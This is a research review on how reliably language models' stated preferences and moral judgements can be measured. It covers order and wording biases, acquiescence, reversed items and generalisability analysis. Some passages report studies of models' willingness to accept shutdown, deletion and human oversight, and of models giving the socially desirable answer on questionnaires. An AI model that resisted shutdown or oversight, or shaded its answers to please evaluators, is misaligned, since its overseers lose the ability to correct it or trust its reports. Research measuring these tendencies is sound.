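*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) asked models which of two wrongs was morally worse. It presented every pair in both orders, which it describes as standard practice. The effect of position varies between models and between sets of questions. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between common first names. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the name listed first 82% of the time, while Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini did so 51% of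 the time. With invented city names, GPT-5 Mini picked the one listed first only 39% of the time, so a correction worked out on one set of questions may be wrong for another.

The option labelled A usually also comes first. Swapping the contents of the two options can't show whether a model favours the letter or the position, so the researcher also has to print B above A in half of the prompts. Huang (2026) varied letter and position separately in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the position effect reversed when the possible answers were A and B instead of "yes" and "no".

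### When the average hides the effect

In July 2026, *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (Won, Jang and Kim, 2026) put 18 value dilemmas to nine models in Korean. Each model answered each dilemma 40 times with a single letter, 20 times in each order of the options. On a dilemma about fairness, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B every time in both orders, so it chose each value exactly 50% of the time. Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the options changed places, and chose the same value 93% of the time.

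Studies often summarise such data with an index of how concentrated the choices are. The index is twice the distance between the average preference and 0.5, averaged over all the dilemmas. A model that always picks the same value scores 1, and an even split scores 0. Opus scored 0.34 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.06. DeepSeek chose the same letter most often in both orders on all 18 dilemmas, and Opus did so on 11. Won and colleagues call this position lock, and an auditor who saw only DeepSeek's index score might mistake it for neutrality.

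Some apparent locks are due to chance. If a model has no preference and gives 20 answers in each order, each order has a 41.2% chance of a majority for A and the same chance of a majority for B. The two majorities therefore match with probability 2 × 0.412², or 34%, which would produce about 6 locks in 18 dilemmas. Opus had 11, well above this, but Claude Sonnet 5 had 9, which could easily happen by chance.

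Won and colleagues first queried Opus through Anthropic's command-line program. When they switched to the ordinary API, its locked dilemmas fell from 11 to 7 and its index rose to 0.66. With reasoning switched on, the locked dilemmas fell to 4 and the index was 0.64. DeepSeek's index rose from 0.06 to 0.63 once it could reason. Won and colleagues conclude that the low figures were not evidence of neutrality, but they don't treat the higher ones as the models' true values.

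This is a fault in the summary, since the 40 answers contain enough information to avoid it. Alongside the average, a study should give the result for each order, or at least the share of questions with the same majority letter in both orders and the share expected by chance. Won and colleagues also recommend giving the concentration index for the questions that aren't locked. For Opus, it was 0.62 on the seven unlocked dilemmas and 0.17 on the eleven locked ones. But 0.62 can't be used as an estimate for all eighteen, because selecting the dilemmas on which the letter changed also tends to select those on which the model had a clear preference.

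A later model, Claude Opus 5, still had the same majority letter on 3 of the 18 dilemmas in Korean. A few finely balanced dilemmas could partly explain this. In English, it had the same majority letter on at most one dilemma at every level of reasoning effort.

### The words "yes" and "no"

When a model answers "yes" to a moral question, it affirms what the question proposes, uses a particular word, and picks the option in a particular position. Huang separated these three factors using twenty well-known moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice someone for the greater good. Ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families answered in 23 configurations, with 1.35 million calls in fresh contexts. The main analysis uses 18 of the dilemmas because some models refused the other two.

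The method starts with two opposite questions, "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" A model that approves should answer "yes" to the first and "no" to the second. Suppose that when "yes" is printed before "no", a model answers "no" to each question 90% of the time. Its approval rate is then 10% by the first question and 90% by the second, a difference of −0.80. Suppose that when "no" is printed first, it answers "no" to each question 60% of the time. The approval rates are then 40% and 60%, a difference of −0.20. The average of the two differences, −0.50, is the bias toward the word "no". The remaining −0.30 of the original −0.80 is the bias toward the option printed last.

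Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched off had a difference of −0.91, close to the maximum magnitude of 1. Of this, −0.70 came from the word and −0.21 from the position. A single yes/no question would reveal very little about that model's moral views on a dilemma it was undecided about.

GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning looked almost unbiased on the same test, at −0.08. To check whether models also favour affirming regardless of the word used, Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral letters and varied which one meant yes. Luna then showed a pull of +0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed, the largest of any model tested. The yes/no version can't isolate this preference, because "yes" always affirms and an opposite pull towards the word "no" can cancel it out. A preference for affirming is close to acquiescence. Huang distinguishes it from sycophancy because no user had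 expressed a view to side with.

Reasoning reduced some of these effects. It shrank Sonnet 4.5's overall difference by about 0.70. Luna's overall difference stayed near −0.08 at every level of reasoning, but its tendency to affirm fell from 0.42 to 0.22, an improvement that the yes/no test did not detect.

To test for a steady underlying judgement, Huang also had the models rate how acceptable each of the two courses of action was. The ratings used 24 combinations of scale, wording and direction, including scales from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. A model's stance on a dilemma is the average rating of one course minus that of the other, on a scale from −1 to 1. Changing the rating question moved the stance by only 0.10 to 0.21, depending on the configuration, and the models kept the dilemmas in much the same order. When the models instead stated a decision in their own words, 97.5% of replies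 committed to one course, and the stances in those replies had a median correlation of 0.87 with the ratings.

A model can have a consistent view of a dilemma and still give contradictory yes/no answers about it. It is unclear whether that view would hold if the story changed, because the stories stayed fixed and the models may well have seen these dilemmas in training.

The contradictions were largest where a model was nearly undecided. Huang describes this with a logistic curve,

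p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ ± m)/s))

where p is the probability of choosing one course, θ is the stance from the ratings, m is the push from the wording or layout, and s is how gradually the choice shifts as the stance changes. The sign before m depends on which way the prompt pushes. If m and s are both 0.2 and the model is undecided (θ = 0), the two versions of the question give 73% and 27%. At a stance of 0.8, the same push gives 99% and 95%.

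A test of easy questions will therefore make almost any model look robust. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas and still showed little effect, which is good evidence that the wording hardly changes its answers. Gemini 3 Flash also had a small average effect, but it was close to undecided on only three dilemmas, so its result is weaker evidence of robustness.

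### Endorsing a statement and its opposite

For rating scales, the equivalent of asking both "approve" and "oppose" is to include statements that point in opposite directions. In a personality questionnaire, someone who is anxious should endorse "I worry about things" and reject "I keep my cool". Meyer and colleagues used this to separate a trait from a habit of answering towards one end of the scale. If θ is the respondent's level on the trait, b the habit and m the midpoint of the scale, the expected averages are

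worry statements: θ + b

calm statements: 2m − θ + b

The trait score is the scale's midpoint, m, plus half the difference between the averages. The habit is half their sum, minus m. On a five-point scale, a model that averages 4.5 on the worry statements and 3.5 on the calm ones has a trait score of 3.5 and a habit of +1. Its anxiety score would have been 4.5 on a questionnaire with only worry statements.

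Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 models, with each item in a fresh context, and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. Among people, average scores on opposite kinds of statement correlated negatively (−0.69 to −0.82), as they should if people differ mainly in their traits. Among models the correlations were positive (0.61 to 0.81), so models that scored high on one kind of statement tended to score high on its opposite too. Five models gave the same number for every item. The researchers calculated that response habits account for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9% to 16% of the variation between people.

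The models clustered near the middle of each trait, so these percentages aren't the result of training giving all the models the same strong traits. That could in principle have made them high, because they describe differences between models.

Across 29 personality and risk scales and tasks, Meyer and colleagues found that models appeared less consistent as the share of reversed items rose, with a correlation of −0.95. On scales where nearly every item pointed the same way, Cronbach's alpha, a common estimate of reliability, was between 0.85 and 0.96. On scales with a balance of regular and reversed items, the correlations between items fell to about zero. Meyer and colleagues also found that these response habits were stable within a model, so the habits may have helped the classifiers in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* recognise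 individual models from their questionnaire scores.

Acquiescence can't be the whole explanation, because some models leaned towards the low end of the scale. The results come mostly from small models. Forty-six of the 56 are open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and half of those have 7.5 billion or fewer. Across the scales that allowed the comparison, the ten proprietary models had an average bias of 0.23, compared with 0.48 for the open ones and 0.09 for the average person. The study measured personality and risk, not values, so it gives a strong reason to use reversed items in value questionnaires but doesn't estimate how large the problem is in them.

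### Answers that make a good impression

Reversed statements don't detect socially desirable responding, psychologists' term for giving the answer that sounds best. A model that responds this way agrees with "I keep my promises" and disagrees with "I break my promises", as a trustworthy model would.

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tested for such responding by changing the instructions. Nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, played 50 invented characters and filled in a personality questionnaire twice, once answering honestly and once trying to make a very good impression. Their ratings of single statements were much more flattering in the second case. The shift was much smaller when the models had to choose between statements that were about equally desirable.

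If a model's "honest" answers already make the best possible impression, the second set of instructions can't change them, and the model will appear free of the problem even if it isn't. The experiment also measured characters the models were playing, with traits the researchers had chosen in advance.

Many questionnaire items make it obvious what they measure. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, rewrote items to hide this and gave them to eight open models. Answers to items about the same trait or value became less consistent. This may be because the models had recognised the topic of the original items and given the approved answer, or because the rewritten items were less clear.

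### Having to choose

A prompt that allows only two answers hides any reluctance to choose. Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, asked eight models about short stories of acceptable, contested and wrong behaviour. About 85% of replies took a clear side when a model could reply with any sentence, compared with 99% when it had to pick a lettered statement.

In the position-lock study, Claude Opus 4.8 refused to pick a letter in 74 of 720 attempts through the ordinary programming interface, but never through the command-line program. Adding a system prompt typical of agent software was enough to eliminate the refusals, compared with 85 of 720 in a matched run without it. Won and colleagues also found that their own software had recorded refusals as choices. On one dilemma, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined or hedged in 26 of 40 replies, but the software took any A or B in the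 text as the answer, which made the model appear position-locked when it wasn't. Researchers can avoid this by offering a "neither" option, or by letting the model write freely and counting the replies that don't commit.

Forced choices can follow strong patterns even when there is little reason to prefer either option. Blumer and colleagues studied this with names, numbers and fictional cities. For each category, they made 200 pairs and showed each pair in both orders with 50 different wordings of the question, giving 20,000 comparisons per model. All five models favoured larger numbers, which won 70% to 79% of the time, and names popular among babies born in 2020, which won 65% to 75%.

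The strength of these preferences, and sometimes their direction, changed with the wording. "Which one would you put first?" led the model to choose names that came earlier in the alphabet, which is a sensible reading of the question. "Please identify your preferred option" also gave unusual results, for no obvious reason. Differences between wordings accounted for about 1% to 20% of the variance in win rates. But for Gemini 3 Flash, a test found no more variation between wordings than chance would produce on names or numbers.

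Blumer and colleagues separately counted how many choices would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking. When the options were numbers, "Which one would you put first?" gave the most consistent answers, with only 0.2% of choices needing to change, compared with a third for "Which of the two numbers do you personally fancy?" However, the more consistent wording had turned a question about liking into one about numerical order.

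### Translations and paraphrases

The best-known evidence that models are consistent comes from Moore and colleagues (2024), who used GPT-4 to generate about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics and tested models such as Llama 3 and GPT-4o in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. They measured inconsistency as the distance between the probabilities a model gave to the possible answers, on a scale where a complete reversal scores about 0.46. The larger models were relatively consistent across paraphrases and translations, and between multiple-choice and open-ended questions. On related questions about a single topic, Llama 3 had an average inconsistency of 0.19, compared with 0.29 for a group of 84 people.

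Models were generally less consistent on controversial topics. Llama 3, for example, scored close to 0 on women's rights and about 0.4 on euthanasia. Part of that difference may come from how the questions were designed. For American topics in English, "yes" meant support in 94% of the uncontroversial questions but only 65% of the controversial ones, so a model that answered "yes" to everything would also have looked more consistent on the uncontroversial topics. Paraphrases don't reveal a preference for "yes" unless some of them reverse the question.

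Later work supports the general finding for current models. In Huang and colleagues' stories, which covered six languages, a model's judgements kept nearly the same pattern across most ways of asking. The median correlation between free sentences and lettered statements was 0.92. Some of this similarity comes from stories that every model judges alike. With what the models had in common removed, a model's profile was still closest to its own profile in another language in 39 of 48 cases, against 5 expected by chance. With free sentences instead of lettered statements, the number fell to 15.

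The same study found smaller biases that swapping the options would not remove. When a reply had to begin with "yes" or "no", models leaned towards "no". When they chose between lettered statements, they leaned towards the one that repeated a word from the question, such as "wrong" in "Was what Finn did wrong?" Negative questions caused the most trouble. When models were asked "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?", the usual scoring rule counted the opening "yes" or "no" as contradicting the rest of the sentence 31% of the time. The sentences themselves gave almost the same judgements as before, so most of the apparent inconsistency came from the scoring rule.

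Translation has a larger effect on difficult choices. When Won and colleagues repeated their 18 dilemmas in English, the average preference on a dilemma moved by about 20 percentage points, and each model changed sides on two to six of them. In Huang and colleagues' study the change was about 10 points, but many of their stories described behaviour that was plainly acceptable or wrong. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures* recommends treating language as an experimental condition and reporting the uncertainty for each language.

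Studies of overall profiles tend to find more stability than studies of single hard choices. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) reports coherent and relatively stable psychological profiles, but notes that stable responses need not indicate stable internal states. A profile averages over many questions, including easy ones, so it can stay much the same even when the layout changes the answers to hard questions.

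People's moral judgements also shift with the order and wording of questions, so some sensitivity is compatible with having values. Huang describes the contradictory answers to "approve" and "oppose" questions as far beyond anything seen in people. *Do large language models rank moral values?* considers it unsettled whether order and wording generally affect models more than people.

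## How much of a measured preference survives a change of question format

Swapping two options or rewording a question doesn't change the task, since the model still picks a letter or rates a statement. Researchers also use tasks that differ much more from one another. They ask which of two outcomes a model prefers, test how bad an outcome must get before the model gives up points to avoid it, and measure how much of one good the model would trade for another. A model with a settled disposition should rank the outcomes in roughly the same order across all these tasks.

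### Two studies that disagree

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a kayak and a 10% fall in global poverty. Each prompt described two states of the world and demanded "A" or "B". The researchers used both orders, usually with ten samples per prompt, and then fitted a Thurstonian model. This gives each outcome a bell curve of utilities with mean μ and variance σ², so that

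P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time. A good fit means that the choices come close to following a single ranking.

The fit improved as models grew. The largest models produced cycles, preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, in less than 1% of the sampled triples, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in language models with scale. They also translated the questions, varied the labels and punctuation, and placed the questions after long software logs, and the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini hardly changed. All of these variations kept the forced choice. When models could answer in free text, the largest ones named the option with the highest fitted utility a little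 over 60% of the time.

The study also offers a way to tell whether a model is indifferent between the options or ignoring them. When choosing between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car when it was $1,000. Its tendency to pick A therefore determined the answer only when the options were close in value.

*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) used a points game. The model is told to earn as many points as possible, then picks 1, 2 or 3 and earns that many. In five of the six categories, picking 3 also brings a penalty, such as a shutdown or a chance of deletion, with an intensity from 0 to 10. In the sixth, picking 2 earns free time instead. Eight models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 50 times at each intensity, always in a fresh context. Only five of the 48 combinations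 of model and category (10.4%) met the study's standard for coherent preferences, and another 26 showed no trade-off at all.

That standard differs from an absence of cycles because it requires a model to give up the points more often as the consequences of taking them get worse, either gradually or in one clear jump, with no reversals. With 50 answers per level, two neighbouring levels with the same true probability of 50% would show a reversal nearly half the time by chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5's choices under capability restriction ranged from 0% to 100%, but the study classed them as a weak trade-off because they changed unevenly. A model that always takes the three points shows no trade-off, but it may simply be following its instructions. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds are somewhat arbitrary.

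The two studies therefore differ in their models, outcomes, instruments and definitions of coherence. Comparing their results can't show which of these differences produced the disagreement.

### Dividing a score among its sources

Generalisability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed in the 1960s and 1970s, deals with measurements that depend on several choices by the researcher. It splits the single error term of classical test theory into parts for each condition of measurement, called a facet, and for each combination of facets. Brennan (1992), in *Generalizability Theory*, separates a G study, which estimates these parts, from a D study, which uses the estimates to plan a better measurement.

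Suppose several models rate several outcomes through several instruments, with repetitions. Some of the variance comes from outcomes that every model favours under every instrument. Some comes from instruments that push an outcome up or down for every model alike. To find out what is distinctive about a model, a researcher needs the remaining three parts:

- V(mo), the model-by-outcome variance, is the part of a model's distinctive ordering that appears under every instrument.
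- V(mio), the model-by-instrument-by-outcome variance, is the part that changes with the instrument.
- V(e) is the variance between repetitions of the same prompt.

With nᵢ instruments and nᵣ repetitions of each, the generalisability coefficient is

G = V(mo) / [V(mo) + V(mio)/nᵢ + V(e)/(nᵢnᵣ)]

It estimates how much of the variance in the averaged scores would reappear with a fresh set of instruments. The number of repetitions, nᵣ, appears only in the last term, so asking a million times through one instrument removes the random error but does not reduce V(mio).

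The same thing happens when people do the measuring. *Examining rater and occasion influences in observational assessments* analysed ratings of 299 students in a clinical environment. Differences between students made up 23% of the variance, those between raters 59%, and those between occasions 18%. A single rating therefore has a coefficient of 0.24. Fifteen ratings from one rater raise it to only 0.29, while one rating from each of fifteen raters raises it to 0.83.

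Work on language models has reached similar conclusions. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, cite an analysis in which increasing the number of repeats from 1 to 20 raised the coefficient from 0.347 to 0.365. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) applies the theory to a score computed from a model's internal activity, and finds that averaging over more prompts can repair comparisons between models that averaging over more test items can't.

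### Five instruments and fifteen outcomes

In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) kept the models and outcomes fixed and changed only the instrument. Eight models answered questions about 15 outcomes through five instruments, with five repetitions of each. The outcomes concern a model's own situation, such as shutdown, repetitive work, human oversight and memory between conversations.

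The first instrument was Mazeika and colleagues' forced choice with its original wording. The second was Mikaelson and colleagues' points game, with the intensity given as a number, and the third was a similar ramp with the intensity described in words. In the fourth, the model directly gave an exchange rate between two outcomes. In the fifth, it predicted a choice it was about to make. Hung oriented all the scores so that higher meant more willing to accept the outcome, then standardised them within each combination of model and instrument, because utilities and switching points have no common unit.

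The analysis requires a score in every cell. Three models were missing scores, so the estimates cover only the other five: GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Source of variance | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome (ordering common to all models and instruments) | 0.1883 | 17.9% |
| Model by outcome | 0.0279 | 2.7% |
| Instrument by outcome | 0.3124 | 29.7% |
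| Model by instrument by outcome | 0.1963 | 18.6% |
| Repetition | 0.3279 | 31.1% |

Apart from random error, the second and fourth rows contain all the differences between the models' orderings. The part that changes with the instrument is 0.1963 / (0.1963 + 0.0279), or 87.6% of their sum.

Imprecise measurement could produce a share above zero even if the instruments had no effect. Hung therefore simulated 200 studies of the same size in which each model had a single fixed set of preferences that determined its responses on all five instruments. The simulated share averaged 27.8%, with a 95th percentile of 36.5% and a maximum of 44.2%. These values depend on how much the simulated models differed from one another. If they differed more than the real models do, the simulated shares would be too low, though the measured share of 87.6% leaves a wide margin for that error.

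The coefficient for the study as run is 0.348. For one instrument asked once, it is 0.051. Hung also projected what larger designs would achieve, and the table is enough to check these projections. With ten instruments and five repetitions,

G = 0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/10 + 0.3279/50) = 0.0279 / 0.0541 ≈ 0.516

Doubling the repetitions instead, with five instruments, gives only 0.378. Reaching 0.80, a common standard for decisions about an individual case, would take about 38 instruments with five repetitions each, or 29 even with unlimited repetitions.

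A retest would make the same data look much more reliable. *Reliability of health-related quality-of-life assessments made by older adults and significant others* defines a facet as random when other conditions could have replaced those used, and as fixed when the study already contains every condition of interest. If the forced choice is the only instrument of interest, it is fixed, and V(mio) counts as part of the model's real score. On Hung's averages, five repetitions of one instrument then have a reliability of 0.2242 / (0.2242 + 0.3279/5) = 0.77. If the researcher wants to generalise to other instruments, the same five repetitions have a coefficient of 0.096. A researcher who only repeats the forced choice would see the 0.77 and could easily take it as evidence of a settled disposition.

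### Which instruments and outcomes hold up

Averaged over all eight models, the forced choice and the prediction of that choice produced almost the same ordering of outcomes, with a correlation of 0.99. The numerical and verbal ramps correlated with each other at 0.86. But neither of the first two measures agreed with the ramps. The forced choice correlated at 0.01 with the numerical ramp and −0.29 with the verbal one.

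The 0.01 is directly relevant to the dispute because it comes from comparing the prompts that Mazeika and colleagues and Mikaelson and colleagues used. Changing the format alone made the ordering unrecognisable. However, Hung did not calculate whether the choices were coherent within each format. A model could have a cycle-free ranking under the forced choice and a quite different but equally coherent one in the points game. Hung collected data to repeat the coherence analysis from *Beyond Mimicry* on the wider set of models, but did not finish the analysis.

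The correlation of −0.29 is weaker evidence than it looks, because with 15 outcomes its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.70 to 0.26, which is compatible with no relationship. Hung also had to write the favourable version of the verbal ramp, because the original covered only unpleasant outcomes. Both negative correlations in the study involve that ramp, and an accidentally reversed scale could have produced them. Hung's check before the run doesn't completely rule this out.

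Some outcomes did much better than the average. For human oversight, the variance between models was 0.154, the part that changed with the instrument was 0.047, and the variance between repetitions was 0.223. The coefficient is therefore

0.154 / (0.154 + 0.047/5 + 0.223/25) ≈ 0.894

Models that were relatively willing to accept oversight under one instrument tended to be relatively willing under the others. Attitudes to criticism (coefficient 0.769) and to the properties of a successor model (0.746) were also fairly consistent across instruments. But even for oversight, a single instrument administered once would have a coefficient of only 0.36.

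Four outcomes had a coefficient of zero: weight deletion, memory between conversations, a reduction in computing power, and being able to leave a distressing interaction. On these questions, Hung's instruments could not distinguish any lasting difference between the models from noise. That is compatible with every model caring about deletion equally. But the variance that changed with the instrument was 0.683 for deletion, the largest of any outcome, so the models did differ, in ways that depended on the instrument. This matters in practice because Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of retired models and to interviewing models before it retires them, and an interview in one format would be poor evidence of how one model's attitude to deletion differs from another's.

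### How much weight the estimate can bear

The 87.6% is a share of two components that together make up only 21% of the total variance, partly because the five models had similar preferences, with average profiles that correlated at between 0.62 and 0.95. As with test-retest correlations, a coefficient falls when the things being compared hardly differ, so a low value here doesn't mean that each model's answers were arbitrary.

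A reader studying a single model may want to know whether its whole ordering of the outcomes survives a change of format, including the part it shares with other models. The variance in the first row of the table then counts as true score, and the instrument-by-outcome variance counts as error. The coefficient is 0.65 instead of 0.348 with five instruments and five repetitions, and 0.21 instead of 0.051 with one instrument asked once. The single-instrument figure is still poor, but Hung's description of the reliability of single-instrument studies as "a twentieth of the variance" applies only to the part of a model's ordering that differs from other models'.

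With only five models, the estimates are also imprecise. A standard interval for the 0.348, based on the ratio of mean squares, runs from about 0.04 to 0.58. Reaching 0.80 would take 15 instruments at the top of that range and hundreds at the bottom. The same method gives about 0.60 to 0.99 for human oversight. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which also had five models in its analysis, reports a coefficient of 0.251 for safety tests, with an interval from 0 to 0.879.

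The absence of Hermes 3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Llama 3.1 may also matter. Hermes 3, a version of Llama 3.1 with different post-training, gave usable answers to only 37% of prompts, often because it ran past the length limit. Claude gave usable answers to 63% and refused 18%. Every scorable exchange rate it gave was exactly zero, which leaves no ordering to analyse. Refusals also depended on the question format. The exchange-rate question drew usable answers 71.9% of the time, compared with 92.3% for the verbal ramp. The results therefore describe only models that were willing to answer in every format, and they exclude Claude, whose developer has given such interviews the most attention.

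Gemini stayed in the analysis even though it answered "zero" to 96% of the exchange-rate questions. Standardising gives its few remaining answers the same spread as a full set of varied scores, so they could have inflated the apparent effect of the instrument. This can't be the whole explanation, because Hung removed each instrument in turn, which gave estimates of 81% to 93%, and each model in turn, which gave 78% to 93%. Standardising also hides any difference in how willing models are overall, because it gives every model the same average.

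Each instrument had only one wording, so some of what Hung attributes to the format could come from the particular words. Separating the two would require several wordings of each instrument. Hung ran the study at a research sprint, sending all 11,528 main requests through one service in 102 minutes, and never built a planned behavioural task. The size of the effect needs replication, but the estimate is so far from the simulations that the format probably had more than a little influence on these answers.

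### Results from other formats

Some studies find a better match. In *AI Wellbeing*, Ren and colleagues (2026) had models rate conversations they had just taken part in and choose between pairs of those conversations. According to *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a review of evidence on pleasure and pain in language models, the two measures correlated at 0.47 on average across 42 models, and the match improved with scale.

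This is easier to reconcile with Hung's results than the headline figures suggest. A correlation across conversations includes the likes and dislikes that all models share, which Hung's coefficient of 0.051 excludes. With these included, Hung's variances imply a correlation of about 0.27 between two instruments with five repetitions each. The remaining difference could come from the material, since a model can read the conversation it is judging but has to imagine being shut down.

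Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, found that a model's priorities in short decisions about everyday dilemmas correlated only weakly with its priorities in long replies that set out 5, 10 or 20 arguments. They tested five families of small open models and inferred the priorities in the long replies from the order in which the arguments invoked each value. Measurement error may explain part of the weakness, since another model had to choose which of 301 values each argument invoked.

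Results are much steadier within a single format. Didenko and colleagues gave 20 models two-option scenarios about cultural values. The models kept the same order across roles, topics, languages and temperatures, even though scores sometimes moved by more than 20% of the scale. The study used only one response format, so it doesn't show whether the order would hold with ratings or free text.

### When models may stay neutral

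A forced choice produces a ranking even from a model that has no clear preference. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested what happens when 24 models can also answer "equal preference" or "depends". They compared two rankings of 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness. The stated ranking came from abstract questions about which of two values matters more, and the contextual ranking from choices in 3,000 written dilemmas about AI systems. (The paper calls the second kind "revealed" preferences, but choosing in a written dilemma is still answering a question, and whether such answers predict behaviour is a separate matter.)

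When the abstract questions and the contextual choices both forced a choice, the match between the two rankings varied greatly from model to model. The match improved substantially when models could answer the abstract questions neutrally and those answers were left out of the ranking. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. Mahajan and colleagues attribute the improvement to filtering, since models no longer had to pick one of two values when they had no firm priority between them. The contextual choices were the same in both comparisons, so the improvement must have come from the change in the stated ranking.

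Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas as well lowered the correlation to around zero or below for many models. Some models chose a neutral answer nearly every time, and the study had to exclude those that did so more than 99% of the time. The remaining decisive answers were too few to rank 16 values reliably, so the low correlation is weak evidence that a model's stated and contextual preferences conflict. "Depends" may also be the most accurate answer to a hard dilemma.

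The question format also changed whether more capable models looked more consistent. Among the 16 models with a published capability score, the match between stated and contextual rankings had no clear correlation with capability (−0.2) when both the abstract and contextual questions forced a choice. The correlation was 0.58 when only the abstract questions allowed a neutral answer. Mazeika and colleagues' finding that coherence grows with scale concerns a different measure, but such a trend needs checking under more than one response format.

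Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by putting each model's stated ranking in the system prompt before presenting the dilemmas. A few models' choices moved closer to their rankings, but many moved further away, including those of every Claude model tested.

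## What happens when a model sees its own earlier answers

In Mahajan and colleagues' last experiment, models saw a summary of their own priorities. In an ordinary conversation, a model sees the specific answers it has just given. If it repeats one of them, it may simply be anchored to its first answer, and it would have repeated a different first answer for just as long. Research on people shows that answers anchored in this way can look orderly.

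### Arbitrary first answers in people

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) asked business students whether they would buy various goods at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked the most they would pay. For a cordless keyboard, students with numbers in the top fifth offered about $56 on average, and those in the bottom fifth about $16. Yet nearly all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for a fine wine than for an ordinary one. An arbitrary number had set the level of the valuations, but each student's valuations still made sense relative to one another.

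The size of the effect is in doubt, since Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis found only very weak anchoring in similar experiments in 2012. But whatever its size, a researcher who checked only whether each student ranked the goods sensibly would not have detected it. Similarly, a model's answers could be entirely consistent with each other and still all depend on whatever it happened to answer first.

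In choice blindness, people defend a choice without noticing that it is not the one they made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues first reported it in 2005, using photographs of faces and sleight of hand. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg extended the finding to moral questions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012). They gave people a questionnaire and secretly reversed two of the statements after they had been rated. When the respondents reread and explained their answers, 69% accepted at least one of the reversed answers, and many argued for the opposite of their original answers.

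These experiments suggest testing a model by varying the earlier answer it sees. Suppose it picks honesty over kindness 95% of the time when the earlier answer shown is "honesty", and 65% of the time when it is "kindness". The model then has a real leaning towards honesty, and the answer shown changes how often it picks honesty by 30 percentage points.

Asking the question twice in one conversation mostly gives the first of these figures, because a model that leans towards honesty will seldom answer "kindness" first. To get both figures, the researcher has to choose which earlier answer the model sees, ideally at random.

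### Showing, hiding and replacing the answer

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) reports the most careful experiment of this kind, though on factual questions. A model first chose between two latitudes for a city. In the second turn, it saw the question again with either its first answer or "xx" in place of that answer. It also saw advice from another language model, described in the prompt as between 50% and 100% accurate, and then gave a final answer.

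The adviser was fictional, and its supposed answer matched the model's first answer, contradicted it or was blanked out. The experiment also either showed the model its first answer or hid it. Combined with six levels of accuracy for the adviser, this made 36 conditions, and Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, answered 2,000 questions in each. Researchers could not hide the first answer from people in the same way, because people would remember what they had just said.

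Gemma changed its first answer in 13.1% of trials when it could see that answer and in 32.5% when it couldn't. These figures are averages over the three kinds of advice, and most of the gap comes from trials in which the adviser disagreed. In those trials, Gemma changed its answer 39.2% of the time when the answer was visible and 85.0% of the time when it was hidden.

The trials without advice are more relevant to test-retest work because they come closest to asking the same question again. In these trials Gemma never changed an answer it could see, but the paper's averages imply that it changed a hidden answer about 12% of the time, because of random sampling and small differences between the two prompts. Retesting in one conversation would therefore have shown 100% agreement, compared with about 88% if the first answer were hidden. Seeing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it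 by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although Gemma had learned nothing new about the city.

Kumaran and colleagues tested three explanations. One was that the model copies the visible answer without rereading the question. They gave it a trivial task, picking the even number out of two, and in some trials replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. The model changed 74.5% of these planted answers, compared with 8.8% of its own, so it was evidently still reading the question.

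The bias might also have arisen because text in the conversation outweighs knowledge stored in the model's weights. To test this, the researchers invented cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that everything the model needed was in the conversation. The bias persisted. The model changed its answer in 17.2% of trials when its earlier answer was visible and in 33.2% when it was hidden.

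Finally, Kumaran and colleagues told the model that the visible answer had come from a different language model of similar size. The gap vanished, with the model changing its answer in 33.2% of trials when the supposed other model's answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. They conclude that the bias comes from a drive for self-consistency, not from anchoring on any visible answer. The same visible answer made the model less likely to change only when the prompt presented it as the model's own. The own-answer effect therefore has to be measured with an answer shown *as the model's own*, and a control with a different label is worth including.

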